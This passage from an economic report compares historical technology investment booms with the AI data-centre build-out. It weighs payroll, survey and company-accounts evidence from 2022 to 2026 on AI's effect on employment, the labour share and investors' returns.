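Shareholders and lenders lost heavily. Global Crossing, which had laid cables around the world, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. Its shareholders lost everything, and its lenders recovered only part of their money. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million. WorldCom, a much larger telecoms company that had committed accounting fraud, went bankrupt in July 2002.

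The cables still worked, and internet use grew throughout the crash. The new owners had paid so little for the cables that they could charge low prices. Internet companies, including Google, later bought or leased unused "dark" fibre cheaply, and the low cost of sending data helped make online video affordable.

The losses came in the middle of the American productivity surge of about 1995 to 2004, and in the same years as the 2001 recession, when many routine jobs disappeared for good. Of these cases, this one comes closest in timing to fast displacement with poor returns for builders, but the causal link is weaker. Unused fibre couldn't do a bookkeeper's work, and the computers and software that could were mostly already in offices. Investors' losses probably affected jobs more by contributing to the recession. Some telecoms workers also lost their jobs because their employers had run out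 of money, not because technology replaced them.

### Who lost, and what was left

| Boom and slump | Who lost most | Did the technology keep spreading? | Labour displacement in the same years |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1835–43 | Shareholders who sold in the slump | Yes | Coaches on the main routes |
| British railways, 1844–49 | Ordinary shareholders, especially late buyers | Yes | More coaches |
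| British electricity, 1882–85 | Early shareholders | Yes, but slowly in Britain | Little |
| American utilities, 1929–32 | Holders of holding-company shares and bonds, especially late buyers | Yes, after a dip | Some, but the Depression cost more jobs |
| Telecoms, 2000–02 | Shareholders and lenders | Yes | Routine jobs, though recession was a major cause |

How quickly workers were displaced depended on what the technology could do and how many places had it. Displacement was not clearly faster when investors lost money than when they did well. Investors' returns depended more on how much they had paid, how much their companies had borrowed, and whether customers arrived before the money ran out.

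Crashes did more lasting damage when they left little usable equipment. Railway track and fibre could serve new owners for decades, but much of the money raised in 1882 went on patent rights and early generators, which better designs soon replaced. An AI data centre's buildings and power connections may last for decades, but its chips go out of date much sooner, so a new owner who bought it cheaply out of bankruptcy might still have to spend heavily on new chips within a few years. AI could continue to displace workers after such a bankruptcy, but this would be less certain than if the whole data centre lasted as long as a railway.

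### Booms that people forget

These cases are a poor guide to how often technology investors lose money, because people remember booms that ended badly. Odlyzko notes that histories seldom mention the railway boom of the 1830s, although it was about half the size of the later one. Technologies that spread without a boom get even less attention. For example, AT&T spent decades replacing telephone operators with machines, without a crash in its shares that drew attention to the investment.

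Returns also depend on the dates chosen. An investor who bought the Nasdaq index at its peak in March 2000 had to wait until 2015 for it to regain that level. But Google's first four investors each put in $250,000 during the same boom, in the late 1990s, and ended up with shares worth over $1 billion, even though many people still doubted the company's business after the crash.

Successful investments can mislead in the opposite way, by making typical returns look too high. The 11.1% average for British electricity suppliers covers only companies that survived long enough for a council to buy them, and Google's early investors are famous because so few people did as well. A fair estimate would include every company that raised money for a new technology, even those that failed quietly or never sold shares to the public. Nordhaus came closer by studying whole industries, and found that innovation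 added only slightly to ordinary profits. On that evidence, heavy losses are a real possibility even when a technology succeeds, but they are not the usual result.

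## Payroll and employment data on AI and jobs since 2022

Researchers could track displaced telephone operators only every ten years, through the census. Payroll companies and tax authorities now record jobs every month, so economists can look for losses almost as they happen. Most studies compare employment before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

National totals show little sign of mass displacement. US unemployment fell to 4% in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but a fall of 6,000 is well within the survey's margin of error. The period covered by Amodei's May 2025 warning of 10–20% unemployment runs until May 2030. Steady totals can also hide heavy losses in one group, as they did for telephone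 operators in the 1920s.

### Young workers in American payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, then compares workers of different ages.

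Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Older workers show no comparable gap.

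The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, both in exposed occupations and elsewhere. When AT&T automated its exchanges, the existing operators suffered most, while younger women entering the labour market mostly found other work. With AI, people who already have jobs have mostly kept them, and the harm has fallen on people looking for a first job. Other occupations have not hired enough of them to make up for this. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by 2%, while employment in every older age group grew.

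Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do, which separates requests that hand over a task from requests for help with one. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, growth in young workers' employment was about 10 percentage points lower. Requests for help had no clear link to young workers' employment and were associated with slightly higher employment among people over 40. This is the paper's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump would not obviously hit occupations harder when people hand more of their tasks to Claude.

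The size of the effect is much less certain. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. In the main sample, the same adjustment reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted figures are clearly better. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be especially good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

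The ADP customers in the sample are larger than the average American firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national household survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in others. Changes to the survey's population weights explain part of this. Young people whom banks and software companies no longer hire may also be finding office jobs in hospitals, schools and government.

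### Whether the fall began before ChatGPT

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements fell more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT was available. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. Morgan Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern, according to Brookings.

In a February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argued that interest rates were a poor explanation for a fall concentrated in entry-level hiring. The August version of their main paper tests this by controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The 18-point gap is almost unchanged, partly because the most sensitive occupations, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing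 industries, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office work.

A second rival explanation is that employers hired too many office workers during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards, and the fall was still continuing in 2026, after interest rates had started to come down. The end of the boom therefore explains falling job advertisements in 2022 quite well, but it explains the fall in employment over the three and a half years since then poorly.

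Several other studies from 2026, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, point in different directions:

- L. C. Tucker of the US Census Bureau found less hiring into entry-level jobs in government records, with a pattern by age and industry similar to ADP's and only a limited role for interest rates.
- William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, blame the business cycle. Employers have been hiring few people and dismissing few, which hurts newcomers most.
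- Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably after allowing for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with ADP's records.
- The California Policy Lab found suggestive evidence in unemployment insurance claims that AI-exposed graduates were being laid off at a higher rate.

The California result is the only one of these about people losing jobs they already had.

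### Chatbot users in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on which workers used AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to monthly tax records up to December 2024 and compared how earnings and hours had changed since November 2022 for chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation.

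Chatbot use was already widespread, and about 43% of employers encouraged it. Where employers also provided training and a company chatbot, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Chatbot users earned more than non-users, but they had also earned more before chatbots arrived.

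Most users (85%) put the time they saved into other tasks. AI also created new work for some, such as checking its output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by a chatbot. These new tasks are a small-scale form of reinstatement within existing jobs. Users were also somewhat more likely to change occupations, and those who did tended to move to better-paid ones.

Early-career employment in several exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Across the 11 occupations, young workers' share of jobs was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out that encouragement lowered this share by more than a third of a point on average at those workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, encouragement explains at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, less than a quarter of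 the decline.

### How both studies can be right

The American study compares age groups across occupations, while the Danish one compares AI users with non-users within an occupation. A fall that affects users and non-users equally appears in the American comparison but cancels out in the Danish one.

Suppose two accounting firms each employ ten trainees. One adopts AI and needs only eight. The other does not adopt it, but loses clients to its cheaper rival or expects to buy the same software next year, so it leaves two vacancies unfilled and also ends up with eight. An economist who compares the two firms finds that AI had no effect. Another, who compares young accountants with young electricians, whose numbers have not changed, finds a fall of 20%. Both measurements are correct, but the second does not prove that AI was the cause, because two bad years for accounting would produce the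 same numbers.

Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this limit and give reasons to think the shared effect is small. The 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of non-users said that AI had not affected their pay. These findings are good reasons to doubt an effect on whole occupations, but they are weaker evidence about young people, because a hiring freeze for trainees barely changes an occupation's total hours, and a survey of employed people leaves out anyone who was never hired.

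A similar problem affects a study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, which found that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI, as Brookings notes. The US household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had a job don't count towards any occupation's unemployment.

The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones, in December 2024, when most workers who used AI did so by typing questions into a chatbot. Over the next 18 months, AI agents became able to carry out long tasks by themselves, so an updated Danish study could find larger effects.

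### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November 2026, up 71% from October and the highest November total since 2022. The year-to-date total of 692,510 is 41% lower than a year earlier. Employers attributed 20,992 of November's cuts, or 28%, to AI, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same data. They have attributed 142,393 cuts to AI so far this year, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

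Those 142,393 cuts equal about 0.1% of American payroll jobs, and American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count also depends heavily on a few big announcements. November's AI figure was more than 16 times October's. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut 20–30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030. Ohio, where the company is based, recorded 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year before. Procter & Gamble's four-year plan, much of which is probably about machines in factories and warehouses, may therefore account for most of November's AI layoffs.

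Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer-goods makers and insurers are now joining technology companies in citing AI as a reason for job cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record.

An employer's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence of their cause. Brookings points out that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI than in admitting to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Investors may also reward the explanation, as they seemed to when Block's shares jumped 25%. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI spending, in which case AI is the reason for the layoffs but hasn't taken over the work. Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast argue that a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources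 Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). That would at least make it possible to check the plan later.

Employers' announcements can also understate AI's effect on jobs. Employers who fear bad publicity have a reason not to mention AI, and a company that stops hiring graduates has no layoffs to announce.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, but in August 2025 it reversed the decision and admitted that it still needed the workers. The payments company Klarna had said its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting human agents again because the quality of service had suffered. Klarna's total workforce still kept shrinking. In both cases AI did part of the job worse than managers had expected, which protects jobs but also lowers returns on AI investment. Two cases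 are too few to show how common this is.

### The falling labour share

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the International Business Times reported in December. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (This measure is lower than the labour share of about 60% in some economic models, partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work.)

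Makridis and Johnston, writing in ProMarket about their own working paper, provide the most direct evidence that AI could be responsible. They use records covering more than 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024, and compare industries in the same state that differ in their exposure to AI. An industry with exposure one standard deviation higher had about 10% more output by 2024, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger wage bill. If labour starts with 60% of output, workers receive 0.6 × 4.8, or about 2.9, of every 10 extra dollars. Makridis and Johnston conclude that this lowers the labour share by five percentage points, but their figures imply a fall of just under three, from 60% to 57.2%. (The share falls by 5% of its original level.)

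Makridis and Johnston's results fit the payroll data in one respect, which is that employment grew where AI mainly helps workers and did not clearly change where it can do the work without them. But the gains began in 2021, which they attribute to early business tools such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Few firms were using such tools then, and office-based industries were doing unusually well because of the pandemic, so AI probably caused only part of the difference.

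The labour share can also fall for reasons unconnected with automation. It had been falling slowly for decades before ChatGPT, and economists still disagree about how much of that decline came from offshoring, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies with few employees. Inflation may have contributed recently, because many employers adjust pay only once a year. Consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October and output per hour by about 2%, so hourly pay would have needed to rise by nearly 6% to keep workers' share steady.

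The data-centre boom could lower workers' share of gross income even if AI replaced nobody, because gross income includes the money that firms need to replace worn-out equipment. Suppose gross income is $100, of which workers receive $50. New data centres then add $1 of income, but their owners make no profit because they need all of it to replace ageing chips. Workers still receive $50, but their share falls to 49.5%.

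### How much displacement so far

The ADP figures give a rough upper limit on the share of jobs displaced by AI. Workers aged 22–25 hold less than 10% of the jobs in the sample, 57% of them were in exposed occupations in 2022, and employment there has since grown 21 percentage points less than elsewhere. Multiplying these gives a limit of 1.2% of all jobs, or about a third of a percent a year. The true figure is probably well below that, because the calculation attributes the entire gap to AI and assumes that nobody who missed out on these jobs found other work. Losing 1.2% of jobs would lower the labour share by at most 0.6 percentage points, and by less in practice because young workers earn less than average.

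Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind much faster, by 5–6% a year. The gap reached 15% in July 2025, after 32 months, and grew by another 4 points in the next 11 months, so it has not accelerated even though AI has improved a great deal. At this rate, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. That is less than the half of entry-level office jobs in Amodei's original forecast, but much closer to it than one would guess from an unemployment rate of 4%.

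Each kind of data could miss some displacement.

| Data | Main result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| US payrolls (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 19% gap for ages 22–25 in exposed occupations | Part-time staff, contractors and most small new firms |
| Danish registers (Humlum and Vestergaard) | No effect on users' pay or hours above 2% | Effects shared with non-users, and anything after 2024 |
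| US industry records (Makridis and Johnston) | More jobs in exposed industries | Losses in one occupation or age group that gains elsewhere offset |
| Announced layoffs (Blumenfeld) | Fewer cuts in 2026 than in 2025 | Jobs that employers never fill |

The American evidence is particularly weak on hours. The main ADP sample counts only full-time employees, not the hours they work, so a cut in overtime would not affect it, and someone moved to part-time work would look the same as someone who had left. The base-pay figures, which have barely changed, also exclude overtime, bonuses and commissions.

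Freelance writers, translators and illustrators are not on their clients' payrolls, so a client can stop buying their work without announcing a layoff. Workers abroad are even harder to track. If an American company replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI system, the jobs disappear from Philippine statistics and American employment does not change. If the company moves junior programming work to India, American payrolls show fewer young programmers, just as they would if it had replaced them with AI.

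## Survey and financial evidence on returns to AI spending

Payroll records show whether employers cut jobs, but not whether their AI spending paid off. Companies that use AI rarely list it separately in their accounts, so most evidence about their returns comes from asking executives. The accounts of companies that build AI are more useful, because AI now makes up much of what they buy and a growing part of what they sell.

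### What executives report

About 90% of executives believe AI has not yet made their companies more productive, according to *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026). The figure comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia put the same questions to executives at nearly 6,000 firms between November 2025 and January 2026.

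Executives reported how adopting AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee in your business" over the previous three years. The options were a rise or fall of more than 5%, a smaller rise or fall, or no effect. Across the four countries, 89% chose no effect, and in the United States 91% did. Counting small effects as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%, Yotzov and colleagues estimated an average gain of 0.29% over the three years.

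Only 69% of the firms were using AI. Even if the 11% of firms that reported an effect were all users, about five in six users had noticed no effect. More than 90% of executives also reported no effect on the number of people they employed. So neither forecast had come true at a typical firm by January 2026.

The same executives expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% over the next three years and to reduce their workforces by 0.7%. American executives expected a 2.3% increase in sales per employee and a 1.2% reduction in their workforces. These effects are small compared with Amodei's forecasts. Executives' predictions have been informative in the past, but too extreme. When firms expected their sales to grow 10 percentage points faster than those of other firms, their sales grew only about 5 points faster.

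A second survey found larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 finance executives in the United States how much AI had changed their company's revenue and number of employees. Subtracting the change in employees from the change in revenue gives a gain in revenue per employee of 0.6% for 2025, and the executives expected 1.8% for 2026. Their direct estimates of the change in output per worker in 2025 were about three times as high as that 0.6%.

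Baslandze and colleagues think the difference is mostly a delay, because staff get faster at their tasks before the company sells more. Some of the saved time may also never lead to extra sales. *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group surveyed about 12,000 frontline employees, and 42% said AI saved them eight hours a week. Half said they were not using the time for more strategic work.

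A small productivity gain can still be a decent return if the company spent little on AI. The median large company in the finance executives' survey planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small one $357, mostly on subscriptions. Suppose a company sells $200,000 of goods per employee and keeps a quarter of any extra sales as profit. A 0.6% gain would add $1,200 of sales and $300 of profit per employee, roughly the cost of the AI. A 1.8% gain would add $900 of profit, about three times the cost. Neither survey measured profit, so the share of executives who saw no productivity effect is weak evidence of how many companies earned a poor return.

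Executives have unpublished information about their firms, but they can't observe what would have happened without AI. Many don't know how their staff use it, and those who championed it have a reason to report success. Hardly anyone could notice a 0.5% change in sales per employee, so an answer of "no effect" often means no large effect. The surveys are good evidence that few firms had seen big gains by early 2026, but they don't reliably show the size of small gains, and they predate most of this year's improvements in AI agents.

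### Gains in company accounts

The best evidence of gains at firm level comes from company accounts. In a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. More productive firms may adopt AI first, so comparing users with non-users directly could exaggerate its effect. To avoid this, they assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms, which its own managers could hardly have influenced. They found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%, with no fall in employment.

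That is far above what executives report. Part of the difference may come from the method, since industries that adopted AI early in America may have been modernising in other ways too. Aldasoro and colleagues also attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning more capital per worker, so a clear gain in productivity can come with an ordinary or poor return. If a worker's annual output rises from $100,000 to $104,000 and that took $40,000 of extra capital, the return is 10% before wear and tear. If it took $80,000, the return is only 5%.

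Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI has hardly paid off outside the technology industry. According to Rogelberg, Slok pointed out in mid-2026 that the profit margins of the "Magnificent Seven" (the largest American technology companies) had risen from about 15% to 25% since early 2023, while those of the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 had stayed near 10%. Slok expects gains elsewhere eventually, but fears a "painful repricing" of shares if those gains take longer than investors expect.

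His figures are consistent with AI doing little for adopters, but also with AI helping them a lot while competition passes the savings to customers, as happened to the insurer. The rise at the top does not clearly show AI's value to users either, because Nvidia, one of the seven, earns much of its profit by selling chips to others in the group.

### Job cuts without higher returns

*AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Among companies that had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce. This share was nearly the same whether a company reported high returns, low returns or worse results than before. The companies with the largest gains used AI to make their existing workers more productive.

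This survey is the most direct evidence among the adopter surveys that companies can cut jobs without earning more. It does not show how many people lost their jobs, and Gartner's Helen Poitevin described the cuts as mostly small and one-time. Some of these companies would have cut staff even without AI, and others may have done so to pay for it. The result also does not show that layoffs lower returns, since companies with poor returns did not cut staff more often than the rest.

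Investors also seem unsure about such layoffs. Ma and his colleagues studied how share prices moved when American public companies announced AI-related job cuts. The average change was close to zero, and Block's 25% jump was an exception. Investors may already have expected some of the cuts, so the announcements would have had less effect on prices. Ma's explanation is that layoffs make the remaining staff hostile to AI, which wastes the investment. He found that companies whose employees wrote more favourably about AI were more productive, though good management might explain both.

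Ricoh, a business-services company, shows how replacing workers with AI can lose money. It paid consultants about $500,000 to automate insurance claims processing, then paid $200,000 a month in AI fees. Staff fell from 44 to 39. Rogelberg reports that the work cost three times as much as it would have by hand. At $60,000 each, five salaries come to $300,000 a year, an eighth of the annual fees. Ricoh eventually tripled the division's productivity, but that is profitable only if there are many more claims to process.

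### Builders' accounts in late 2026

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated from company results that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table combines his figures for planned spending with quarterly results from 王 (2026), a Chinese news report titled *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates minus its capex.

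| Company | Quarterly revenue | Growth on the year | Free cash flow in the quarter | Planned capex for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46.0bn (cloud only) | 39% | −$33.5bn | $220bn |
| Microsoft | $33.2bn (Azure cloud only) | 48% | $18.6bn | $170bn |
| Alphabet | $30.7bn (cloud only) | 103% | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $64.6bn (whole company) | 26% | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn |

Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $17.8 billion, or 39% of its revenue, and Google's made $11.1 billion, or 36%. Profit figures make a company look better during a building boom, however, because the cost of equipment is spread over the years the company expects to use it. If a company buys $100 billion of equipment and expects to use it for five years, it subtracts only $20 billion from its profit in the first year of use, and nothing before the equipment enters service.

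Cash flow is misleading in the opposite direction, because it counts the whole $100 billion at once. It also includes items that have little to do with AI returns, such as a $5.2 billion European fine Alphabet paid. Microsoft's cash flow looked better partly because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late. The rating agency S&P Global expects six large builders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and not to recover until about 2029.

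The largest technology companies increasingly need outside funding to pay for AI investment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) adds Oracle to the four companies in the table and puts their combined capex at over $400 billion in 2025, about four times the 2020 figure of $97 billion. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the five companies' combined cash from operations for the first time. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* includes an estimate of about $7.5 trillion in possible funding for $6.6 trillion of data centres, but only if the largest companies spend all their operating cash on them for five years.

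A separate company now often borrows to build a data centre and rents it to a technology company, so much of the debt does not appear on the technology company's balance sheet. If the separate company borrows heavily, a modest fall in earnings can wipe out its investors' profit, as happened with Insull's holding companies. A long lease to a company as strong as Microsoft protects the investors until the lease expires. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the value of the building and chips then depends on demand and on how far technology has advanced.

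Model developers are in a weaker position than cloud companies. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Revenue had grown by about 50%, so the loss per dollar of sales fell from roughly $1.50 to $1.10. Some of OpenAI's spending goes to research and training future models, so the loss does not prove that it loses money on each customer.

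The trend since then is less encouraging. In October OpenAI put its annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year at its current rate) at $50 billion, about $20 billion below earlier reports (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). Amodei feared this kind of shortfall for a developer that orders computing power years in advance.

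### How much revenue a data centre needs

A data centre pays for itself if its yearly revenue covers the loss in value of its equipment, its running costs and the cost of capital. The cost of capital is what lenders and shareholders could expect to earn elsewhere at similar risk. In symbols, the revenue needed is

R = K/T + C + rK,

where K is the price of the equipment, T its useful life in years, C the yearly running costs and r the cost of capital.

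In this example, an owner has $100 billion of equipment, $15 billion a year in running costs and a 10% cost of capital. If the equipment lasts five years, the owner needs $45 billion a year in revenue to cover $20 billion of depreciation, $15 billion of running costs and $10 billion of capital costs. If it lasts three years, depreciation rises to about $33 billion a year and the total to about $58 billion. The last column below shows what the owner earns on the original $100 billion if revenue is $50 billion a year in every case.

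| Useful life | Revenue needed each year | Return if revenue is $50bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | $39bn | 21% |
| 5 years | $45bn | 15% |
| 3 years | $58bn | 2% |
| 2 years | $75bn | −15% |

The formula slightly overstates the amount needed because it applies 10% to the full $100 billion every year, even though the owner recovers part of the money each year. An exact calculation gives $41 billion over five years and $55 billion over three. Buildings and power connections, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates make up about a third of the cost of an AI campus, also last longer than chips. If they last 20 years, the $45 billion falls to about $40 billion.

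The useful life of an AI chip is hard to predict because the chip can become unprofitable long before it breaks. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the rent customers will pay for an old chip falls until it no longer covers the power bill. Goldman Sachs lists the economic life of AI chips first among the assumptions that determine how much capital the build-out will need.

Optimists estimate that equipment can earn back its cost in roughly a year at the prices customers pay to rent it. In Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion and holds about 1,170 racks of 72 chips each. That is $97,000 per chip, including the building and power supply. If yearly running costs are 15% of that, the owner must rent out every chip around the clock at almost $13 an hour to recover the money in one year. Meeting the five-year condition takes $5 an hour. An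 estimate that counts only the chips, or assumes they are never idle, greatly understates the payback time.

Rents also fall. If the $100 billion of equipment brings in $60 billion in its first year, $45 billion is left after running costs, which suggests a payback in a little over two years. But if revenue then falls by 25% a year, the owner earns a return of less than 4% a year over five years. An owner who recovered the full $100 billion in the first year would still do well, even if rents halved each year afterward.

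Sceptics doubt that AI companies will find enough customers. Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that the boom is a bubble that will be expensive for society when it bursts. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that building $500 billion of data centres a year would require $2 trillion of annual revenue, and that the industry would fall $800 billion short. The payback formula gives a lower requirement of about $1.1 trillion a year after five years of such spending, when the industry would have $2.5 trillion of equipment in use. The requirement would reach $2 trillion only if companies had other large expenses, such as research and sales staff, or needed a higher profit.

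The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also suggested that AI adoption by large American companies might have peaked in 2025. In British data from Yotzov and colleagues, however, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% during that year.

Recent results support neither extreme. By the third quarter of 2026, the three cloud businesses' annualized revenue was about $157 billion higher than a year earlier. The five big spenders' capex in 2025 was a little over $400 billion. At $45 billion a year per $100 billion of capex, they would need about $180 billion a year. For a one-year payback, they would need more than $400 billion.

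This comparison is crude. The capital spending includes warehouses, unfinished buildings, and spending by Meta and Oracle, whose extra revenue is not counted in the $157 billion. Some of the revenue growth is ordinary cloud business, and some comes from AI developers that pay their bills with investors' money. If those investors stopped funding them, cloud revenue would fall.

### Cheap competitors

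Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on benchmarks, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

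Many companies can rent out the same open-weight model, so its price tends to fall towards the cost of the chips and electricity it uses. Suppose a task costs an employer $10 in staff time and a model can do it for $1 of computing. If only one developer has a good enough model, that developer might charge $6, which saves the employer $4. Once an open-weight model can do the task, the price falls towards $1 and the saving rises to almost $9. The employer then has more reason to automate, but the developer loses most of its profit on the task.

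A short lead also leaves little time to recover the cost of training. A developer that spends $3 billion on a model and has a year before free competitors catch up must earn $3 billion above its running costs in that year. With a three-month lead, it must earn profits at a rate of $12 billion a year. It can then train a better model, but that also costs money.

Benchmark scores probably overstate how easily customers can switch. A bank may pay extra for reliability, legal guarantees or a product its staff already know, and on the hardest tasks a small lead can be worth a lot. Because open-weight models also need chips, competition between models threatens developers such as OpenAI more than data-centre owners, who may rent out more computing when each task gets cheaper. Data-centre owners lose pricing power when there are more chips than customers want.

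### The fall in share prices

On 29 October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day fall since the company went public, although it had just reported that cloud revenue had doubled. Its advertising revenue and cash flow had disappointed investors. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After another drop on 4 December, the Nasdaq stood slightly below its level of 5 November, Xinhua reported.

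A share price falls when investors expect less profit than before or want a higher return for taking the risk, and this can happen while the company's investments still make money. Suppose a builder spent $60 billion on data centres that investors expect to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely. If investors want a return of 5% a year, the business is worth $200 billion. If they then expect only $8 billion a year, its value drops by a fifth, to $160 billion. Recent buyers of the shares have lost money, but the data centres still earn 13% a year on what they cost. If investors still expect $10 billion but want 6%, the value falls by a sixth with no change in profit.

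The falls do make new projects harder to finance. If the cost of capital rises from 10% to 12%, each $100 billion of equipment has to bring in another $2 billion of revenue a year. Cutting the useful life of chips from five years to three would matter much more. But a company that can't raise money can't keep building once its own cash runs out, and Microsoft can fund itself for longer than OpenAI.

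### Whether AI must replace 250 million jobs

In October 2026 several news sites reported that the AI industry could recover its costs only by replacing 250 million jobs. *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026) gave that figure, and *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs* (Blake, 2026) noted that the United States has only 159 million payroll jobs.

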